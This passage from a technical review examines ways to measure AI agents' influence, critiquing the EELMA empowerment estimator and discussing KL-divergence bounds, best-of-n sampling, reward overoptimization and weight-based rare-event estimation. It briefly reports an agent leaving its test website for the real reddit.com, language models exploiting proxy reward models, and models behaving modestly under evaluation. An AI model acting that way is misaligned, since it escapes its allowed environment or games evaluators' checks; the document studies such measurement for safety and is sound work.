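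3. Train one score for how well the later state fits the current state alone, and another for how well it fits the current state and action together. Both use InfoNCE, with the later states of other runs as the wrong candidates.
4. Subtract the first score from the second, and average over all steps.

With ideal training, the first score equals log [P(s\*|s) / P(s\*)] plus an offset, and the second equals log [P(s\*|s,a) / P(s\*)] plus another offset. The subtraction cancels P(s\*) and leaves the log-ratio in the definition plus the difference between the offsets.

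Myers and colleagues point out that a constant offset is harmless when the estimate serves as a training reward, because it shifts every option equally. The offset does matter to an evaluator who wants a figure in bits, and EELMA's may not even be constant. EELMA's scores are trained only to identify which later state belongs to a given state and action, and adding the same number to all the scores for that state and action doesn't change the result. The offset can therefore differ between actions. Myers and colleagues also trained their scores to identify the right action for a given later state, which ideally leaves only a single constant.

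Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains after the subtraction. A simple way to remove the offset would be to subtract from each score the log of its average exponential over the candidates, as the InfoNCE formula already does. The result would still be a difference between two approximations.

With EELMA's batches of 256, InfoNCE caps each of the two scores at 8 bits. If the current web page already shows which of the 256 later pages belongs to the same run, the first score is close to 8 bits without the action, and training gains little from learning what the action adds. EELMA could then miss real influence, even though its published estimates are all far below 8 bits.

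### Games with known answers

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games small enough for them to estimate empowerment by counting. In Gridworld, a GPT-4o-mini agent moved toward a random goal on a 5-by-5 grid. In one version, immovable boxes confined it to two squares. In another, the boxes left a path open. In a third, the agent could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent moved four disks among three rods and could not place a larger disk on a smaller one.

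They estimated the empowerment of each game state from 800 recorded runs, both with EELMA and by counting. Across game states, the rank correlations between the two estimates were 0.80 to 0.94. The agent can stand in at most 25 squares of the grid, and the disks have 81 possible arrangements, or 14 if one ignores which rod is which. The results also made sense, since empowerment was lowest for the agent shut into two squares and highest for the one that could push boxes. Legal moves also scored higher than illegal moves, which left the game unchanged.

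The empowerment values used as ground truth are plug-in estimates from counts, so they are probably too high. For a state that occurs 200 times, with three possible actions and 20 possible later states, the usual formula gives an overestimate of about 0.14 bits. The average count-based estimate was only 0.13 bits in Gridworld and 0.30 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The high correlations therefore show that EELMA ranks states much as counting does, but they are weaker evidence that its values in bits are accurate.

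In a further test, a small language model reworded every description of a game state, so that the same position appeared in many different sentences. The table gives average empowerment and the typical (root-mean-square) error per state compared with the original counts, both in bits.

| Method | Gridworld, average | Gridworld, error | Hanoi, average | Hanoi, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, original text | 0.134 | – | 0.295 | – |
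| EELMA, original text | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
| Counting, reworded text | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

The counting method fails when the descriptions of states are reworded. It then underestimates empowerment, the opposite of the plug-in errors described earlier, because empowerment is conditional on the current state. If a description occurs only once, the data contain only one action and one later state for it, so the estimated information is zero.

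EELMA handled the reworded Gridworld well. In the reworded Tower of Hanoi, its average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the counted value, yet the table gives a smaller error than for the original text. These two results are hard to reconcile, because if the average is 0.27 bits too low, the root-mean-square error over the same states must be at least 0.27 bits, unless the two calculations weight the states differently. Song and colleagues accept in their appendix that EELMA "degrades substantially" in this case.

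The error also depended on how much the researchers changed the embedding model. On the reworded Gridworld, it was 0.107 bits when they left the embedding model unchanged and 0.056 bits when they adapted it lightly. Training collapsed when they retrained all of it or just its last two layers. An error of 0.107 bits is large compared with an average of 0.134, and evaluators of a real agent would have no counts with which to detect it.

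Empowerment also rose and fell with success when the researchers altered the agents. Removing the instructions to reason step by step lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and it lowered average reward too. Letting the agent see its three previous steps raised empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Among open models, larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma and Llama families showed no clear pattern.

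### Web browsing

WebArena is a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks, such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: GitLab (a site for sharing code), Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. They compared EELMA's estimates with *discounted reward*, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes. Each cell below gives empowerment in bits, then discounted reward. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between the two across the three models.

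| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42; 0.032 | 0.51; 0.063 | 0.38; 0.035 | 0.94 |
| Reddit | 0.42; 0.015 | 0.71; 0.054 | 0.39; 0.032 | 0.86 |
| Shop administration | 0.36; 0.046 | 0.46; 0.069 | 0.36; 0.060 | 0.83 |
| Shop | 0.50; 0.070 | 0.69; 0.066 | 0.55; 0.059 | −0.11 |

Song and colleagues report strong correlations, from 0.83 to 0.94, in the first three domains. They use the symbol for a rank correlation, but with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The published averages give rank correlations of 0.5 for GitLab and Reddit, 1 for shop administration and −0.5 for the shop.

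With only three models, the correlation can depend on one of them. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment and the highest discounted reward in all three of the domains that fit the claim. Between the other two models, the one with higher empowerment had lower reward on both GitLab and Reddit. The result also depends on the discount, which favors faster completion. On Reddit, o3 completed the most tasks, 18 of 105, but had the lowest empowerment. With plain success rates instead of discounted rewards, the correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.19 on Reddit and from 0.83 to 0.29 for shop administration. The discount is defensible, since an agent that reaches its goals quickly does have more control, but the evidence that empowerment tracks ability then comes mostly from one fast model.

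The researchers suggest that the shop was different because its tasks require reasoning about prices, so a lack of control over the site was no longer holding the agents back. This is plausible. An agent that misreads a price may visit the same pages and leave the site in the same state as one that reads it correctly, so measuring their empowerment over the site can't distinguish them.

A broader comparison added a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B. Across all 16 pairs of model and domain, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was 0.39. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven if the pairs were independent, which they aren't because each model appears four times. The 12 pairs in the table above, which exclude Qwen, give only 0.43, so Qwen isn't the main reason for the weak result.

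Empowerment correlated with reward more strongly than five simpler statistics from the same runs. The correlation was 0.16 for the entropy of the states an agent visited, 0.09 for the entropy of its actions, and −0.04 for the share of states it covered. EELMA probably captures something that variety of behavior does not, but 16 data points are too few to estimate how much.

### High scores without success

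The customer-service tests used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests by calling an airline's or a shop's software tools. Testing three sizes of Qwen2.5 in both domains gave six data points, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between empowerment and reward. A correlation at least this strong would again occur by chance about one time in seven, and Song and colleagues treat the figure as descriptive because the results differed between the two domains.

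In the airline domain, empowerment rose with reward. In the retail domain, nearly all runs failed, and weaker models had higher empowerment. These models made many invalid calls, and different invalid calls returned different error messages. A correlation pooled across both domains can hide this reversal. The rank correlation over all six points would still be 0.77 if empowerment and reward ranked the three airline points in the same order and the three retail points in opposite orders, with every airline point above every retail point on both measures.

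A better estimator would not solve this problem, because when an agent's mistake determines which error message appears next, its action and the next state really do share information. In the two games, illegal moves scored low only because they left the position unchanged. The researchers could leave error messages out of the state, but then they would be deciding which effects matter, and empowerment was attractive because nobody would have to make that decision. They make a related point about options that are worth little, noting that one strong job offer can give a person more power in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

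On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B produced another high empowerment score without success. In 43 of 106 runs, the agent left the copy of Reddit and opened pages outside the test site, more than twice as often as any other model. More than half of its 229 visits outside the site were to the real reddit.com, and most of the rest were to blank pages or Reddit's help site. These visits raised its empowerment because they gave it access to more states, but they didn't help it complete its tasks. Song and colleagues attribute the visits largely to the agent confusing the copy with the real site.

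Empowerment was misleading here as a measure of skill, but it worked as a warning that an agent had left its test environment. A list of the addresses the agent visited would have given the same warning without any estimation.

### The login experiment

One intended use of EELMA is to flag when an agent gains access to something important. The ICML lay summary of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* says the measure "automatically highlights moments when an agent gains unexpected access or influence". The evidence is an experiment with the shop's administration pages. WebArena normally logs the agent in, but in this experiment the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in.

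GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never logged in during its 182 runs, and neither did GPT-4o without memory during its 20 runs. The next table gives the average empowerment of GPT-4o's typing actions.

| Entry | Number of actions | Average empowerment, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
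| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

Overall, valid entries averaged 0.365 bits and invalid ones averaged −0.127. Song and colleagues found this difference significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats the 989 entries as independent. The entries come from at most 182 runs, so the true uncertainty is larger. The difference for usernames alone was not significant, because only 22 were invalid.

The difference between valid and invalid entries is probably real, but it doesn't show that EELMA could serve as an alarm. An alarm would have to distinguish valid entries from everything else the agent does, and the experiment compares them only with invalid ones. On the ordinary version of the same site, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits over all its actions, more than the average valid entry here. The two environments differ, but if ordinary browsing scored similarly in both, an alarm sensitive enough to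 catch a typical valid entry would also go off often during ordinary browsing.

Usernames also scored higher than passwords, which is odd because only the password completes the login. One possible reason is that a valid username shows that the agent has already found the credentials and is likely to log in. The username would then predict the future partly because of what it shows about the agent. The agent's access was also to be expected, since its tasks required it and the standard prompt in the paper's appendix includes the address of the page with the passwords.

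### Why some estimates are negative

Mutual information can't be negative, and neither can a single action's contribution to it when averaged over the later states the action can lead to. A later state has a negative log-ratio if the action made it less likely, but the states the action made more likely always make up for this in the average. So the figure of −0.152 bits for invalid passwords must come from error.

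Song and colleagues attribute the negative estimate to limited samples and approximation, and describe it as a lower bound on the true value. The attribution is right, but the estimate is not a lower bound, because subtracting one approximation from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, as with learned entropies. If the state alone gives 4.9 bits about the future, the state and action together give 5.0, and training captures 4.8 and 4.6 bits respectively, the estimate is −0.2 bits instead of 0.1. An offset that varies between actions can also raise or lower the estimate.

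The true average for invalid passwords is at least zero, so the negative estimate there is off by at least 0.152 bits. Nothing suggests that errors are smaller where the estimates are positive, and many of the differences between models in WebArena are smaller than 0.152 bits. Comparisons between models can still be sound if the errors are similar for all of them, but an evaluator would have to check that.

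### The theorem about reward

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect empowerment to track success, which they take from Myers and colleagues. In that earlier work, an assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. It did well in simulations. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a simulated human scored 91 points with this assistant and 69 with one that acted at random. The theorem is meant to explain why empowering someone helps them reach their goals. For γ close enough to 1, it states that

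√E ≤ (β/e) J

E is the discounted total of effective empowerment over a run, in nats. J is the average reward over all the goals the person, or here the agent, might have. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how strongly the agent prefers better actions. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large β almost always chooses the best action. The theorem can be rearranged to show that J is at least e√E/β. This is only a lower bound, so low empowerment would not imply low reward, and the bound shrinks as β grows. Nobody knows β for a language model agent, so nobody can calculate this bound from its measured empowerment.

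The proof has three main steps:

1. When γ is close to 1, the look-ahead is so long that the direct effects of the current action have faded. The action can then predict the later state only by revealing which goal the agent is pursuing. So empowerment is at most the information that actions give about the goal.
2. An agent whose preferences have strength β still chooses partly at random. If the values of its options lie between 0 and 1, its choice reveals at most (β/e)² nats about its goal.
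3. Multiplying β/e by the average reward before squaring gives (βJ/e)², and the theorem follows.

Because of the first step, the theorem concerns what can be inferred from an agent's actions, but someone evaluating influence needs to know what those actions cause. Suppose an agent is told which of two rooms to end up in, and begins by writing the room's name in a private note. The note affects nothing, but it counts as 1 bit because it predicts the final room perfectly.

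The third step has a gap. The average reward is at most 1, so including it tightens the upper bound, and the proof doesn't justify the tighter bound, which can fail. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and two actions, the right action for the goal is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 1. The agent then picks the right action 73% of the time, and its choice reveals 0.111 nats about the goal, but the formula in the third step allows only 0.072. The theorem's other assumptions may rule out such cases in the long-horizon limit, but the published argument doesn't show this.

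To adapt the theorem to language models, Song and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to J, equal to the entropy of the agent's actions divided by β. With this bonus, the inequality holds almost regardless of how much reward the agent earns from its tasks. Empowerment can never exceed the entropy of the actions, so once the discounted total of that entropy reaches e², or about 7.4 nats, the bonus alone satisfies the inequality, even for an agent that never earns any task reward. An agent that keeps acting with some randomness always reaches this total when γ is close enough to 1, which is the only case the theorem covers.

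The assumptions are also unrealistic. One is that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, which makes emptying a shop's catalog as likely a goal as finding the price of a printer. Real users want only a tiny fraction of the states an agent could produce, and an agent may be good at reaching those and few others. Another assumption is that the agent can always reach every state. In customer service it can't, because some actions, such as cancelling an order or issuing a refund, may be irreversible. The last assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, which means the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's expected reward. An agent that keeps making invalid calls, or that mistakes a copy of a website for the original, doesn't choose this way under any sensible reward. The case for empowerment as a sign of ability therefore depends on the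 experiments.

### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated EELMA on language model agents. Other researchers have mostly used the idea as a training objective, which requires an estimate to be right about whether empowerment increases, but not about how much. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a programming assistant to suggest code in a way that increases the influence of the person who accepts or rejects the suggestions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to maximize their own empowerment in large game worlds such as Crafter.

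The closest thing to an outside assessment of EELMA is *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), which concerns a different kind of agent. It treats EELMA as the closest earlier method and adapts it to continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, as a baseline. Its main criticism is that methods of this kind measure the empowerment of the agent's current policy, which can be far below the maximum. This is a serious limit for safety evaluation, because a model that behaves modestly during a test will score low even if it could do much more with the same tools on another occasion.

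## The case for computing bounds from the model's own probabilities

EELMA uses only recordings of an agent's runs. Most environments can be studied only through such recordings, but evaluators can also read a language model's own probabilities. When a model writes an email asking for a refund, it computes a probability for every token before emitting it, whereas nobody can write down the probability that the clerk who reads the email will grant the refund. On this view, evaluators should treat the environment as unknown and compute bounds on the model's influence from the model's probabilities.

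### A limit on a whole episode

Suppose a model and its environment take turns. At step t the model chooses an action aₜ, knowing the history hₜ of everything so far, and the environment answers with xₜ. The probability of a whole episode is a product over the steps:

P(episode) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · env(xₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the model's policy and env is the environment's unknown way of responding. Now let a reference policy π₀, such as the same model before its latest training, act in the same environment. The probability Q of the episode has the same form, with π₀ in place of π. The environment responds in the same way to the same history and action, whoever chose the action, so its terms cancel when we divide P by Q:

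ln [P / Q] = Σ ln [π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)]

The average of this over the model's own episodes is the KL divergence between the two distributions of episodes. It equals the expected sum of the divergences between the two policies at each step. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same cancellation for a policy that makes a single choice.

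The result extends from episodes to outcomes because of the *data processing inequality*: processing data can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. Anyone who could tell from a company's final accounts which policy was used could tell at least as well from the complete log. The outcome distribution therefore can't diverge from the default by more than the episode distribution does. If the policies differ by an average of 0.05 nats per step over 1,000 steps, no outcome distribution can diverge by more than 50 nats, or 72 bits.

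This limit holds for any environment and any way of dividing up the outcomes, even with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ outcomes. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't conflict with McAllester and Stratos's theorem. It can show that a model has little effect compared with the reference, but not that the model has a large effect.

A developer could enforce the limit. Before each token, software can compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions. If it exceeds 0.05 nats, the software can mix the model's distribution with the reference's until the divergence is at most 0.05. The total for 1,000 tokens then cannot exceed 50 nats, though the model may lose some of its ability.

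The model's probabilities also give an upper bound on effective empowerment, without any reference policy, because they give the entropy of the model's choice at each step. If a model chooses one command with probability 0.97 and three others with probability 0.01 each, that entropy is 0.24 bits, whatever the commands do to the world. Evaluators could check EELMA's estimates against this bound, as long as the recorded state included everything the model had seen.

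### Estimating the divergence between two language models

Evaluators can't sum the divergence over every possible episode, so they still have to sample. But they can compute the log-ratio of each sampled text exactly, so they only have to estimate the average. The simple method is to draw texts from the model and average ln P/Q. Some texts are less probable under the model than under the reference, so with few samples the average can be negative, even though the true divergence can't be.

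*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives a method that reduces this noise. Suppose that at some point in a movie review, the reference gives "good" and "bad" equal chances, and the model gives "good" a 90% chance. The plain method records 0.59 nats when the model writes "good" and −1.61 when it writes "bad". The new method records the average of these two values weighted by the model's probabilities, 0.37 nats, whichever word the model writes. It does this at every position in the sampled text. The estimate is still right on average, is never negative, and never has a higher variance than the plain one.

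They tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, before and after training it to write positive movie reviews. The divergence between the two versions was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the plain method and 0.11 for theirs. The plain method would need about twice as many samples to match that. A popular alternative, which adds a correction term to keep each sample's value positive, gave 6.28 ± 2.54 nats. Its spread was so wide because the correction term is occasionally enormous.

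The probabilities must be the ones the software samples from. Some sampling settings prevent the reference from ever picking improbable tokens, which makes the divergence infinite as soon as the model picks one. The randomness must also be fresh, unlike the seeded language model's described earlier. Neither method will detect a rare branch of behavior that no sampled episode enters.

### The best of 16 draws

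*Best-of-n sampling* is a simple way to optimize a model's output. It draws n answers from a reference model, scores them, and keeps the best. Its divergence and optimization power both have exact formulas, which give different numbers of bits.

Assume that the scores are continuous and never tie. Let u be the share of the default probability that lies on answers at least as good as the chosen one, so that 0.01 means the top 1%. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. With 16 draws, the chosen answer is at u if one draw lands there and the other 15 are worse, so answers at u become more probable by a factor of

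16 (1 − u)¹⁵

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-16 selects. The average of ln(1 − u) is −1/16, so the divergence is

ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits

Optimization power is instead the average of −ln u. For the best of 16 draws, it equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 = 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits. The table also includes a policy that picks at random from the top sixteenth of answers.

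| Policy | KL divergence, bits | Average optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0 | 1.44 |
| Best of 16 draws | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| Random choice from the top sixteenth | 4 | 5.44 |

Part of the difference is the baseline of 1.44 bits that optimization power gives to a random draw. For the policy in the bottom row, this baseline accounts for the whole difference. Best-of-16 is less selective, because 36% of the time none of its draws is in the top sixteenth. After we subtract the baseline, its optimization power is 3.43 bits, which is still more than 2.65 bits.

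The rest of the difference comes from luck. Optimization power measures how rare a result at least as good is by default, while the divergence measures how much the selection changed the odds. Best-of-16 makes no answer more than 16 times as probable, so the log-ratio never exceeds 4 bits, but a draw in the top 1/1,024 of answers has at least 10 bits of optimization power. An answer at the 25% mark has 2 bits of optimization power, but its log-ratio is −2.2 bits because best-of-16 makes such answers less probable than they were by default.

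A limit on divergence still implies a limit on optimization power. Aouad and colleagues base their own bound on a standard inequality, by which the average of any quantity f under P is at most D(P‖Q) + ln(average of e^f under Q). Applied to a multiple of −ln u, with the multiple chosen to give the tightest result, it shows that an average optimization power of m nats (for m above 1) requires a divergence of at least

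m − 1 − ln m

A divergence of 1.84 nats therefore allows at most 6.2 bits of optimization power, and the 50 nats in the earlier example allow at most 79 bits. These bounds hold for every fixed ranking of outcomes, so an evaluator can use them without knowing which outcomes a model is optimizing for. This is probably the best argument for the approach.

The formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is exact only if the reference model never gives the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as the true value. If the model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, best-of-n can't diverge from the reference by more than 1 bit, however large n is. The formula is very accurate for long texts. If no single answer has a probability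 above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats by their theorem.

### Divergence as a budget

Developers already use KL divergence to limit optimization when they train language models on a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In the standard reference, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments and optimized a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose at first but fell with enough optimization, because the language model was exploiting the proxies' errors.

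With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed the curve

R = d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

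Aouad and colleagues also accounted for the amount of preference data. If the scores of the reference's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-16, the actual gain is 1.77σ, close to the limit of 1.92σ. But the gain also can't grow faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in scores.

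These results show that divergence limits what optimization can achieve, but not that it measures how much optimization has occurred. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same score, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare methods. They point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either score, while a very small, well-aimed change could greatly alter behavior.

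### Where the bound is loose

The same problem is worse for agents. Suppose training has taught a model to open every email with a greeting that the reference uses once in 1,000 emails. This adds about 10 bits of divergence per email but doesn't affect anyone's decisions. Writing a wrong digit in an account number, which the reference does once in 100 times, adds only 6.6 bits but sends the payment to the wrong person.

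An evaluator could group all the texts that have the same effect and compare the probabilities of the groups. The divergence between groups is smaller, and it is still a valid bound if the environment treats all the texts in a group alike. However, the model doesn't report the probability of a group, which is a sum over every possible wording. Grouping works best when the agent directly chooses from a short list of commands. Many agents now write long reasoning before each command, so the probability of a command depends on all the reasoning that might have come before it. Including the reasoning tokens in the calculation keeps the bound valid, but every rephrased thought then counts as possible influence.

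The bound also loosens as runs get longer. If the reference obtains a refund on 1% of runs, a model that always obtains one diverges from it by 4.6 nats on that outcome. At 0.05 nats per step, the limit reaches this value after about 92 steps and then no longer rules out any refund rate. At the same rate, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has a limit of 5,000 nats. Keeping the total to 50 nats would allow only 0.0005 nats per token, which would make the model nearly indistinguishable from the reference at most steps.

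A small divergence can also allow a large increase in the probability of a rare disaster, because it is an average. With a divergence of 1.84 nats, an event with a default probability of one in a million could occur on about one run in six. (Evaluators can also reverse this calculation, using measured event rates to get a lower bound on the divergence.) Best-of-16 has this divergence, but it can raise the probability of such an event to at most 16 in a million, since it never multiplies any probability by more than 16. For rare disasters, a limit on the largest ratio is therefore much more useful than a limit on the average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives formulas for best-of-n that cover a whole family of divergences, from the average log-ratio to measures dominated by the largest one.

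The bound also requires a reference policy that gives nonzero probability to everything the model does. If the reference is an agent that never acts, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the model acts. If the reference is the previous version of the model, the divergence can be zero even when both versions would empty the same bank account. Choosing the right reference is a separate question, but this method works only with references whose probabilities can be computed.

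Access is a more practical obstacle. The method of Amini and colleagues needs the full next-token distributions of both models, and a company that sells access to a closed model may reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. Models from different companies also tend to divide text into tokens differently, so an evaluator can't compare them token by token. Developers can make these calculations for their own models, but outside evaluators will need the developers' cooperation.

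### Limits from what the model reads

A language model also assigns probabilities to the tokens it reads, which give a different bound. The average surprisal of the incoming text limits how much the model can learn from it. If an agent reads a 200-token status report with an average surprisal of 2 bits per token, it learns at most 400 bits about its environment.

By Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, the extra entropy a controller can remove, compared with the best blind controller, is at most the number of bits it gathers. A model that can only flip switches can't remove any entropy without reading them, so if it reads three of the panel's ten switches, it can remove at most 3 bits. It reaches that limit by setting those three and leaving the others alone.

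In a given situation, one bit of information can be worth more than one bit of control. Suppose a fuse, equally likely to be in either of two positions, decides which of two buttons works. The working button puts the whole panel into one fixed setting, and the other does nothing. The panel and fuse together have 11 bits of entropy. A model that presses a button blindly succeeds half the time and leaves an average of 6 bits, so it removes 5. A model that first looks at the fuse always succeeds and removes 10, so the one bit it learns from the fuse adds 5 bits of control.

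The theorem still holds because its blind controller may start from any distribution of states, as Touchette and Lloyd note in their proof. If the fuse's position were already known, a blind controller could remove 10 bits, so the theorem's limit here is 11. To apply the theorem to an agent, an evaluator therefore has to know the most that any blind action could achieve from any starting point. That maximum depends on the environment and can't be determined from the model's probabilities.

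The theorem also covers only a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes an extension from entropy to other costs and applies related ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow. None of these results gives an evaluator a way to find the blind maximum for a company's email system.

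### Estimating behavior from the weights

All the estimates so far require running the model, and a million runs will probably not produce a behavior that occurs once in a billion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit group, hopes to calculate such probabilities from the network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. An evaluator who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

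ARC's guiding conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that this kind of reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. An algorithm would use this explanation, which might be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people.

The clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network when its inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution. They never run the network. Instead, they proceed as follows:

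1. Describe the inputs by their means, their covariances and, if needed, higher-order statistics called *cumulants*, which measure departures from a normal distribution.
2. Calculate how multiplying by the first layer's weights changes these statistics.
3. Approximate how the layer's nonlinear function changes them.
4. Repeat for each layer and read off the mean of the output.

In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of this method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current software does less well when measured by running time. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

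The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In networks that rarely gave a certain output, the researchers compared their method with drawing about 5,700 samples, which takes the same amount of compute. Sampling is worse than guessing zero when the output's probability is below about one in 5,700. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that.

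Nobody has extended this to trained networks of any practical size. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The plan is to record each new piece of structure as it forms during training, since finding it all afterwards may be infeasible. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of identifying such structure and using it in an estimate. ARC's public contest to improve its algorithms, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), also concerns random networks.

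In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple math problems by running it, but nobody can predict the rate from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. By contrast, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of networks, has shifted from trying to understand networks fully toward work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

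Even if this approach succeeded completely, evaluators would still need data about the world. ARC accepts that the only way to find out what people ask a model is to observe them. It considers this safe because data that no one has tampered with haven't been shaped to look good to the model's developers, whereas the model may have been during training. For an agent, evaluators would also need to know how clerks, customers and other software respond to its actions. The KL bound doesn't require this information, because the environment's terms cancel, but an estimate of how often an agent causes a particular outcome does.

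## The case for measuring effects on chosen outcomes instead

The simplest way to learn how often an agent causes a particular outcome is to run an experiment. An evaluator lists the outcomes that matter, such as a wrongly paid refund, a deleted database or a changed vote, then runs the environment many times with the model and many times without it, and compares how often each outcome occurs. On this view, evaluators can ignore total information. A company that wants to know whether an agent will lose its money has little use for knowing how many bits of the company's email archive the agent changed. The statistics are also much easier, because the evaluator only has to count whether each outcome occurred, instead of dealing with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible documents.

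### Bits from a single event

Measuring one event still gives a result in bits. If an event has probability p with the model and q without it, the KL divergence between the two cases, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) writes as kl(p,q), is

kl(p,q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

For an event whose probability rises from 1% to 60%, the divergence is 3.54 − 0.52, or 3.0 bits. The full outcome distribution must diverge from the default by at least as much. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) proves this by reducing every detailed outcome to yes or no and applying the data processing inequality. The same inequality gave the upper bound from the model's action probabilities, so an evaluator with both bounds knows the range that contains the true value. For the model whose steps allowed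 at most 72 bits, the divergence would lie between 3 and 72 bits.

The tightness of the lower bound depends on the event. On the switch panel, the policy that always produces the setting ranked 512th diverges from the default by 10 bits. The probability of the event "the setting is in the top half" rises from 50% to 100%, which gives a lower bound of only 1 bit, equal to the policy's optimization power. The event "the setting is number 512" gives a bound of the full 10 bits, but an evaluator would have to think of it before looking at the data.

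Sampling error lowers the bound further, though not by much when the event is reasonably common. If the event occurs in 10 of 1,000 default runs and 600 of 1,000 runs with the model, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true probability is below 1.9% by default and above 56% with the model, so the lower bound is still more than 2 bits. This calculation requires no assumptions about the other outcomes, however many there are.

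An event that never occurs in the default runs is harder to handle, as it was for optimization power. If there are N such runs, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the event's default probability is below about 3/N, compared with 4.6/N at 99% confidence. (At 3/N, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5%.) After 3,000 runs the limit is one in 1,000, so if the model causes the event practically every time, the evaluator can certify about 10 bits. If the model causes it on 60% of runs, the evaluator can certify only about 5 bits.

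### Events too rare to count

Some methods estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to occur. *Importance sampling* draws from a modified model that produces the event more often, then corrects for the modification. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a less safe copy of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

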